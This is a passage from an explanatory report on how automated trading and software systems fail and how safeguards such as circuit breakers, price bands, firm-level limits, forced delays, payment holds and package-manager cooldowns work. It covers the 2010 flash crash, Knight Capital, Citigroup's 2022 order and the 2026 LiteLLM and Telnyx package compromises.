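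Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest another possible reason for the recovery. From about the start of the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the public data feed later and later, so some of its prices were out of date. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which the feed began to label these reports as late. The recovery followed immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data and returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to catch up. There was only one pause that afternoon, and there is no identical crash without a pause to compare it with.

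### Safeguards that removed the buyers

The pause in the futures market did not protect individual shares, which had their worst moments after it. Many liquidity providers had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Developers now build this kind of escalation trigger into AI agents. According to the joint report, staff then had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether their own systems could cope with the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their traders could follow only some of the shares.

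Stopping was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, there were almost no buyers left. Some of the remaining quotes were placeholders at absurd prices, which firms posted only because they were obliged to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

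### The dispute over who caused the crash

Many people blamed the high-frequency firms. Kirilenko and colleagues examined this with CFTC records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that bought and sold throughout the day without ever holding much. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then estimated, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price:

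change in holdings = constant + *a* × previous change in holdings + *b* × previous holdings + effects of price changes in this second and the 20 before it + residual

On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the same seconds that the price rose and sell when it fell, while market makers did the opposite. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency traders' did not. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

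This is good evidence that the high-frequency firms did not suddenly change their strategy. They may still have made the crash worse, because selling into a falling market does more harm when buyers are scarce. The 2,000 contracts they sold were few compared with the net 80,000 that long-term investors sold between 2:32 and 2:45. The high-frequency firms may have contributed more to the crash through their trading volume, which accelerated the fund's program.

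The fund's program is a more likely cause, but it was not the whole cause either. By the time of the pause it had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net selling by long-term investors. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. The same rule had done serious harm when buyers were scarce, but it did no obvious harm once they returned.

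Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, suggest why the fund found so few buyers. Normally, when E-minis become cheap relative to the shares in the index, arbitrage traders buy the contracts and sell the shares, which spreads the selling over both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this link broke down, leaving the fund to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. According to an article about their research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school publication, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

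Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) accused the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao of contributing to it by *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. Sarao's software kept four to six very large sell orders visible, far enough from the current price that they were unlikely to trade. Other traders would see a lot of selling that was never going to happen, which was the closest thing to information injection that day.

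According to the American criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible offers to sell the E-mini. He stopped the program placing these orders at 2:40 New York time, just before the steepest fall, but continued another form of spoofing until 2:45. The price fell 3.6% while the program ran, but that proves little by itself because investors had other reasons to sell that afternoon.

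Aldrich and colleagues tested how much such orders usually affect the price. Using data from 34 trading days, they compared the balance of buy and sell orders at each price level with the price change over the next five seconds. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell contracts at the levels Sarao typically used would lower the price by at most 0.0135 basis points. In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points, or 5%. They conclude that Sarao is very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the fund's order in an already strained market is enough to explain it. However, their estimate is an average over mostly ordinary days, and they acknowledge that some programs may have withdrawn in response to his orders.

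In November 2016 the CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that he also admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May 2010, which is less than admitting he caused the crash. The evidence best fits an account in which a large order reached a market that had lost most of its buyers, high-frequency firms made matters worse, and Sarao probably played a small part, although nobody can test how much each contributed by rerunning the afternoon without it.

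### The eighth server at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order settling its case against the firm, traces the failure to a program that routed orders to exchanges. The router received a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares, and sent out smaller "child" orders until it had bought all 1,000.

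An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If it ran again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg from all eight servers, which would have made reusing the flag safe, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

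When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Several warnings and limits could have led someone to stop it.

| When | Warning or limit | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | 97 automated e-mails naming the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
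| After 9:30 | Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full | This information did not reach the router |
| After 9:30 | A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Exceeding the limit did not block further orders |
| After 9:30 | A monitoring screen on which senior staff saw large positions building up | It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when volume was high |

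The account also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from. Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router remained connected to the market. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which let the flag activate Power Peg on those servers too. The new code was a natural thing to suspect because it was the most recent change.

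By the time Knight stopped the router, 212 customer orders had produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Its trades also disrupted prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

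### What a stop after five minutes would have saved

The $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million, 89% less.

Knight probably did not lose money at a constant rate. The failed fix spread the fault to more servers, and very large positions are usually more expensive to unwind than small ones. Both would have made losses in the first five minutes lower than average. But Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so trading may have been heaviest at the start. The SEC's order does not break the loss down by minute.

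If the $2 million limit had been automatic, it would have worked much faster than any person. Knight's unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. Had they built up evenly in the account with the limit, they would have exceeded it in less than a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

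Even with no such limit, Knight could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also found that a simple double-check of the installation or proper monitoring of the e-mails could have prevented the episode. The e-mails arrived about once a minute for an hour and a half before the first faulty trade. Faster warnings would not have helped unless someone was responsible for reading them.

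Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live price quotes. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

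### How far two famous failures can be generalised

In both cases the damage grew while people were working out what was happening. The steep part of the 2010 fall lasted about four and a half minutes, too short for an investigation, and no single firm could see the whole problem. Knight had much more time and could alone have stopped the trading. A kill switch that staff were ready to use would have solved most of Knight's problem, but in 2010 the firms that switched off their own systems helped cause the collapse in individual shares.

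Like the famous hoaxes, these two cases cannot show how often automated trading fails or how often a safeguard succeeds. The 2010 case does allow a small comparison. The joint report found only two other one-day sales of equal or larger size in the E-mini during the previous year, and neither set off a comparable crash, which suggests that size alone was not enough.

Hindsight also makes Knight's warnings look more obvious than they may have been at the time. The SEC's findings come from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them, and they do not include how many similar e-mails Knight's staff received on a normal morning. If staff usually received only a few, ignoring 97 was careless, but if they received thousands, hardly anyone would have noticed these, and Knight's main mistake was sending a serious warning in the same form as routine messages.

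## Circuit breakers and hard limits in markets: how they work and whether they help

A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone in a market, including people who did nothing wrong, while a hard limit inside a brokerage stops only that firm's orders. Regulators now require both. Whether an automatic $2 million cap would have contained Knight's losses in 2012 is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Whether a trading halt calms a market depends on what traders do when they expect one, and economists still disagree about that.

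### Halting the whole American market

American exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The thresholds below come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), and the last column shows the index level for each, assuming a previous close of 7,000.

| Fall from previous close | When it can trigger a halt | Length of halt | Index level |
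|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes | 6,510 |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | At least 15 minutes | 6,090 |
| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Rest of the day | 5,600 |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, so if the market keeps falling after it reopens from a 7% halt, trading continues until the index is down 13%. During a halt, traders can cancel orders and enter many kinds of new ones for the auction that sets the reopening price. These rules remain in force. NYSE's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced a test for 11 April 2026, and certain member firms must take part in at least one test a year.

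The thresholds have often looked wrong after the next crash. The first ones, set in 1988, were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the current rules permanent, those were falls of 12% and 19% at the time. A threshold fixed in points gets stricter as prices rise, and by July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same falls were only 4.5% and 7%.

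The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but these were still too low. On 27 October that year, a 4.5% fall halted trading for half an hour, and when trading resumed the market kept falling to the second threshold. The next thresholds, 10%, 20% and 30%, were too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow was down about 9% at its lowest. The current percentages date from 2012.

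### Price bands on a single share

For single shares, American exchanges use a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which forbids trades outside a moving band. The LULD Plan gives the formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies. It is 10% for most other shares above $3, and cheaper shares have wider bands. In a sudden fall, an S&P 500 share with a reference price of $100 would go through these steps.

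1. The band runs from $95 to $105, so no exchange may carry out a trade at $94.99.
2. Sellers lower their prices until the best offer is exactly $95. The share enters a *limit state*, and a 15-second clock starts.
3. If buyers take everything on offer at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, normal trading continues.
4. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges, which it can extend by another five minutes.

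The band moves with the average price, so if the average drops to $97, the new band is $92.15 to $101.85. A share that falls gradually can therefore lose a fifth of its value over an afternoon without triggering a pause. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands for large companies double, so the $100 share could then trade from $90 to $110.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Roughly eight out of nine limit states ended without a pause. The committee, which represents the exchanges that run the scheme, sees no need to adjust the bands. But its report mainly compares 2025 with 2024, when the same bands applied, so readers cannot tell from the counts what would have happened without the bands.

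Overnight trading has looser protection. Major American exchanges scheduled overnight sessions, running from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to start on 6 December 2026. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower price band is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. A share that closed at $100 and last traded at $104 as of 7:45 p.m. could trade between $80 and $124.80 all night. Reaching a band does not automatically pause trading. The listing exchange may halt the share, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the session.

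ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading made up 0.8% of the total in the second quarter of 2026. There will be few buyers for a large mistaken order at that hour, and few people in America will be awake to notice it.

### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC's Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, makes a brokerage responsible for the orders that reach an exchange through it, including those its customers send directly. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 and later charged Knight with breaking it. The broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The rule requires appropriate thresholds but lets each firm choose the numbers,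 so a careless firm can set one so high that it blocks almost no orders.

The timing of the check matters as much as the number. Knight's $2 million limit applied only to trades that had already happened.

In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must follow RTS 6, a regulation that fills in the details of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member switches it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped Knight's Power Peg code.

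RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which must cover every exchange where the firm has outstanding orders. Alerts from real-time monitoring must arrive within five seconds of the event, so staff should at least learn quickly that they may need the kill function.

### Which mistaken trades stand

American exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, meaning trades at prices so far from the market that they must be mistakes. Cancelling a trade is difficult because it also affects the person on the other side. Suppose an investor bought Accenture for one cent during the flash crash and sold it a minute later for $39. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold shares she does not own and must buy them at the full market price.

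The exchanges chose the 60% cut-off for cancelling flash crash trades only after the crash, so nobody who bought shares at a very low price that afternoon could know whether the trade would stand.

The exchanges then agreed in advance how far a trade had to be from the reference price before they could cancel it. For a mistake in one stock during regular trading hours, the cut-off was 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for those above $50. For an event involving more than 20 stocks, it was 30%. Knight's fault in 2012 affected 154 stocks, so the 30% cut-off applied, and trades in only six stocks were far enough from the opening price to be cancelled. The other trades stood, which is why Knight had to absorb such a large loss.

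Since October 2022, exchanges have relied mainly on the price bands to guard against trades at mistaken prices. A trade inside the bands during the regular day generally stands, even if one side regrets it. Under the older cut-offs, an exchange could have cancelled a trade at $96 in a share priced at $100, even though the band allowed it.

### The funds that came loose in August 2015

The American market opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds that day, about thirty times the daily average for 2025.

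Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Its price normally stays close to the value of the basket because arbitrage traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do this while trading in the fund is paused. If some of its holdings are paused or have not opened yet, they also cannot be sure what the fund is worth or protect themselves against being wrong. The iShares Core S&P 500 ETF, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, was down about 26% at its lowest, while the index was never down much more than 5%. Anyone whose stop-loss order sold the fund near that low took a loss about five times as large as the fall in the index.

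The pauses did not start the fall, but they did interrupt the trading that normally closes the gap. It is hard to estimate how much of the gap they caused, because buyers were scarce that morning and some funds would probably have traded at strange prices anyway. Pausing trading in one share, even when it looks sensible for that share, can deprive traders of the information they need to price another.

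After that day, the publisher of the S&P 500 also began using prices from all exchanges to calculate the index, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group, made up of exchanges and industry advisers, thinks this probably made the index more accurate in March 2020. Accuracy matters because a market-wide halt based on out-of-date prices could come too late.

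### China's breaker of January 2016

China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. It halted all trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved by 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January 2016, the first day of the rule, and again on 7 January, when trading lasted only about 15 minutes in total. The regulator then suspended the rule.

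*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. Besides the halts, investors were worried about poor economic news and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

Still, the design itself looks bad, because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, everyone who wanted to sell knew that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day.

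### Why an approaching halt can increase selling

As a halt nears, traders sell sooner and so pull the price towards the threshold, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a mathematical model of a market. It compares prices in the same market with and without a circuit breaker, so any difference must come from the rule. Vereckey's article for MIT's business school, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains the reasoning with the help of Hui Chen, one of the model's creators.

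1. During a halt, investors are stuck with the shares they own, whatever news arrives.
2. Shares are therefore riskier to hold through a halt than through open trading, and investors want fewer of them as a halt becomes likely.
3. Somebody has to own every share, so the price must fall until new buyers are willing to take what the others are selling.
4. The lower price is closer to the threshold. A halt becomes more likely, and the remaining owners have more reason to sell.

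Investors who have borrowed to buy shares are under the most pressure to sell before a halt. Suppose an investor owns $500 of shares, bought with $100 of her own money and $400 borrowed from a bank. While the market is open, she can sell as prices fall and repay part of the loan. If the market closes and reopens 20% lower, she has lost all $100 of her own money. So if she sees a halt coming, she will want to sell some shares first, even if she doesn't think they are overpriced.

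In the model, a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. As the market nears the threshold, volatility and trading volume rise steeply, and large falls become increasingly likely compared with equally large rises. In a 2017 draft with the same title, Chen, Petukhov and Wang found that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

Actual halts are too rare to test the model's predictions well, so the researchers also tested them on ordinary days. Using trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the S&P 500 future at the centre of the 2010 crash, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility and abnormal trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely. The rise in volatility accelerated near the threshold, which is consistent with the model.

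That acceleration is the strongest part of the evidence. The rest has an obvious alternative explanation, because a 6% fall usually comes right after terrible news, which makes markets volatile with or without a halt rule. Panic grows in any deep fall, and this could also explain part of the acceleration.

Evidence from China offers some support. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that rose to their individual daily price limits during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of these limits was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Shares that rise this much during a crash are unusual, so it is unclear how far the figure applies to others.

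*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues the opposite for China's limits on single shares, which block trades beyond a certain price but keep the market open. It also cites mixed results elsewhere, including a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors did.

### Four halts in March 2020

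The thresholds the United States adopted in 2012 were first reached at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when 7% falls halted trading four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

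The halts worked mechanically. The SEC found that trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly, and that all of them had reopened within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that were made after the halts had begun.

It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because quoted prices fluctuated less afterwards. The SEC called the effect on volatility inconclusive. Three of the halts came within the first six minutes of the day, which left almost no earlier trading for comparison. American share prices also tend to move most at the opening and settle during the morning, so volatility would probably have fallen without a halt. In some shares it rose after trading resumed. The SEC found no apparent harm and made the rule permanent.

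*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a more careful method, difference-in-differences, which compares the change after an event with the change in a group the event did not affect. Right after the market reopened, volatility was higher and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wider, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Whether the halts succeeded may therefore depend on whether the aim was to smooth prices over the next few minutes or to bring back buyers. A good comparison group is hard to find, though, when a halt stops every American share at once.

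The working group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell as much as 6.07% on 11 March without continuing to 7%, and that on the four halt days it kept falling after the restart and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. The near miss on 11 March is relevant, but it is only one day. The falls after the restart are little help in judging whether people sold faster before the halt, and on 16 March they had only one second of trading in which to do so.

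Trading just before the halts provides better evidence against the magnet effect. WFE, an international association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading at that point. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied nine halts in six countries that month. In most of them, trading volume fell and prices became steadier near the limit. That contradicts the rise in volume that Chen and colleagues found in the E-mini.

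The length of a halt may explain part of the disagreement. Being unable to trade until the next morning can ruin someone who has borrowed, while a 15-minute wait is an inconvenience. In China, only a small further fall after the first halt was needed to trigger the second. Traders in March 2020 also had warning before three of the four halts, because E-mini prices had already hit their own overnight limit, so anyone desperate to sell shares had time to prepare. No study has varied the length of a halt while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation based on length remains a guess, but it fits both the model and the cases.

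The frequency of halts also matters. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, while Chinese share prices reached a 5% threshold twice in four days. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider where prices normally move more, and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading rather than rely on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder as the index approached a 7% fall in March 2020, and thinks the market might have been fine without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related conclusion with a different model, in which a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price.

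### What a limit inside the firm can do

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, which created an order for $444 billion. British regulators, who fined Citigroup's London business about £61.6 million in 2024, found that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually through the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

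A pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss it and carry on. No hard limit rejected the basket as a whole. The exchanges' own safeguards did not prevent Sweden's main share index from falling by about 8% before recovering most of the loss.

The blocks removed 57% of the order, but the rest was still more than 3,000 times larger than the trader intended. The selling algorithm's slow pace helped much more, because it had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the trader cancelled. A $1 billion cap on any single basket would have rejected the order before it reached the algorithm, while still allowing the $58 million sale the trader intended.

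A cap of this kind avoids the main difficulty with market-wide halts. Other traders cannot see how close a firm is to its limit, so they have no reason to rush to trade before it is reached, and a person who has mistyped an order is not trying to avoid the control. If the cap is automatic and covers every route to the market, the firm can work out in advance how the cap will affect its exposure. The Knight and Citigroup cases are consistent with this, but in both, controls were missing or incomplete. When a cap works, the order never reaches an exchange or appears in the price data, so researchers have no public record of how many disasters such caps have prevented or how many valid orders they have blocked.

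It is much less certain that limits inside firms make the whole market steadier, because firms' automatic stops in the 2010 flash crash protected each firm but left sellers with hardly any buyers.

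## Latency rules: what a forced delay can and cannot buy

Forced delays range from less than a thousandth of a second on some stock exchanges to several days for suspicious bank payments. The shortest delays stop one machine from profiting by being slightly faster than another, and rules on releasing official statistics aim to give everyone the data at the same moment. Neither helps anyone find out whether the information is true. A delay of hours or days can help, but only if someone uses the time to check.

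### Delays too short for people to notice

The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of cable. This "speed bump" is too short to give a person time to think, since even reacting to a flash of light takes roughly 200,000 microseconds.

The delay protects *pegged orders*, whose price IEX adjusts automatically when prices on other exchanges change. Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order to buy shares at the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell elsewhere. If those offers are $10.00 and $10.02, the fund's price is $10.01.

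1. The best offers elsewhere drop to $9.98 and $10.00, which makes the midpoint $9.99.
2. A fast trader sees the drop and sends IEX an order to sell at $10.01, hoping that it arrives before IEX has lowered the fund's price.
3. The order spends 350 microseconds in the cable. IEX receives the other exchanges' prices without this delay and lowers the fund's price to $9.99.
4. The trader's order arrives and finds no buyer at $10.01.

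Without the delay, the fund would have overpaid by two cents a share. The SEC cited this protection as a reason for approving IEX as an exchange in June 2016, in a passage that the brokerage Themis Trading quotes on its blog. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS had opposed the application (Fortune, 2016), and the SEC received 474 comments on it.

One legal question was whether other exchanges had to treat IEX's prices as immediately available. According to *SEC approves IEX as a national securities exchange*, a note by the law firm Katten, SEC staff decided that a delay of up to one millisecond made no difference, because orders already take longer than that to travel between exchanges. The delay was acceptable because it was too short to matter to anyone except the fastest traders.

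In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) propose a bigger change, the *frequent batch auction*. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time as they arrive. If a liquidity provider is offering shares at $10.00 and news raises their value to $10.05, the provider tries to cancel the offer while many others try to buy, and a lead of a few microseconds decides who wins. In a batch auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the matching ones at a single price.

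The provider then has until the end of the interval to cancel. If the fastest buyer is 100 microseconds ahead of the provider, the lead matters only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, several buyers may get their orders in and have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05 and leaves little profit from being fast.

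Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private investment of $300 million in 2010 in a cable that carried orders between Chicago and New York slightly faster than before. The 2013 version of the batch auction paper, which suggested intervals of one second, explains why such a cable could pay for itself. Prices that move together on a human timescale stop doing so over milliseconds, so whoever is first can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues add that batching might make small flash crashes less likely, because traders would be willing to offer more shares at each price. This is plausible, but it is only a prediction, and the pause that preceded the recovery in 2010 lasted five seconds, fifty times as long as a batch interval of a tenth of a second.

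### What the speed races cost

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured how often these races happen. Ordinary market data record only completed trades and standing offers, so they do not show who tried to trade but was too late. According to the NBER's summary of the research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the London Stock Exchange supplied all 2.2 billion messages about shares in its FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015. These messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, so the researchers could identify both winners and losers.

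Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and together they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that together the races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. They also estimate that a market without such races would be 17% cheaper to trade in, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain than the London ones because other markets may differ from London in 2015.

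These costs are unrelated to false news. A speed bump would have delayed the first sales after the fake AP tweet by a third of a millisecond, in an episode that lasted about three minutes. Batch auctions might help a little, because a firm that gains nothing from being a few milliseconds faster can use that time for an extra automatic check, such as the price comparison that would have exposed the old United article.

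### Giving everyone official figures at the same moment

For decades, the US Department of Labor gave reporters its employment figures half an hour early, in a locked room with no outside connection. They read the figures, wrote their stories and sent them when officials reconnected the lines at 8:30 a.m. This *lock-up* was an unusual delay because it gave people time to read the information before any machine could trade on it.

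It also gave an advantage to traders who bought the figures from certain news companies, which sent them from the room over very fast lines in a form that programs could read. These traders could act before the public could load the department's web page. In January 2020 the department announced that reporters could no longer use computers in the room from March, and the pandemic then closed the room altogether. Access became more equal, but reporters lost their half hour of reading, and a program can extract a number from a web page long before anyone has read the footnotes.

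In 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers and officials its figures a day early. In 2020, when it could no longer gather reporters in a room, it moved important releases from 9:30 to 7 a.m., an hour before the London Stock Exchange opens. This gave anyone trading shares there an hour to read the figures first, without special access. Currency traders had no such delay because their market was already open. A publisher can thus give traders time to read by releasing information before trading opens, but only in markets that close.

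### Holding a payment that looks suspicious

Since 30 October 2024, a British bank that reasonably suspects fraud by someone other than the payer can hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the instruction. The usual deadline is the end of the next business day. The bank can use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and must normally tell the customer about the hold and why it was made. The bank is liable for any interest or charges that the delay causes.

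This delay applies only to payments that have raised suspicion. If a bank holds one payment in a thousand, the other 999 go through as quickly as before, so the rule can allow several days without disrupting ordinary business. However, it doesn't stop a fraudulent payment that looks normal. It can also fail when the bank calls the customer, who may believe the fraudster and insist that the payment is genuine.

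### How soon malicious software packages come to light

Programmers often reuse packages that other people publish in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and download them with a program called a package manager. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, points out that a new version on these registries becomes available worldwide within seconds. An automatic update can then add it to a project before anyone has looked at it, which is a problem if an attacker has stolen a package author's password and published a malicious version. Many package managers now offer a minimum-age setting, or *cooldown*, which makes them ignore versions younger than, say, seven days.

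The value of waiting depends on how quickly someone finds the malicious version. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases of existing packages. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out all but one, whose removal time is unknown. The other 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would apparently have worked as well as a seven-day one.

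PyPI's records divide this period into two parts. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting to language models, and of Telnyx, a communications package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives these timings:

| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
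| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in those two and a half hours. The number of victims may be lower, since one automated system can download a package many times. Still, the downloads show that a fast response helps little when software fetches the latest version every time, as PyPI estimates 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did.

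PyPI (2025) handled over 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24. These year-round figures leave out the time before a report arrives, which was about half of the total for both LiteLLM and Telnyx. Handling times alone therefore make packages look safer than they are.

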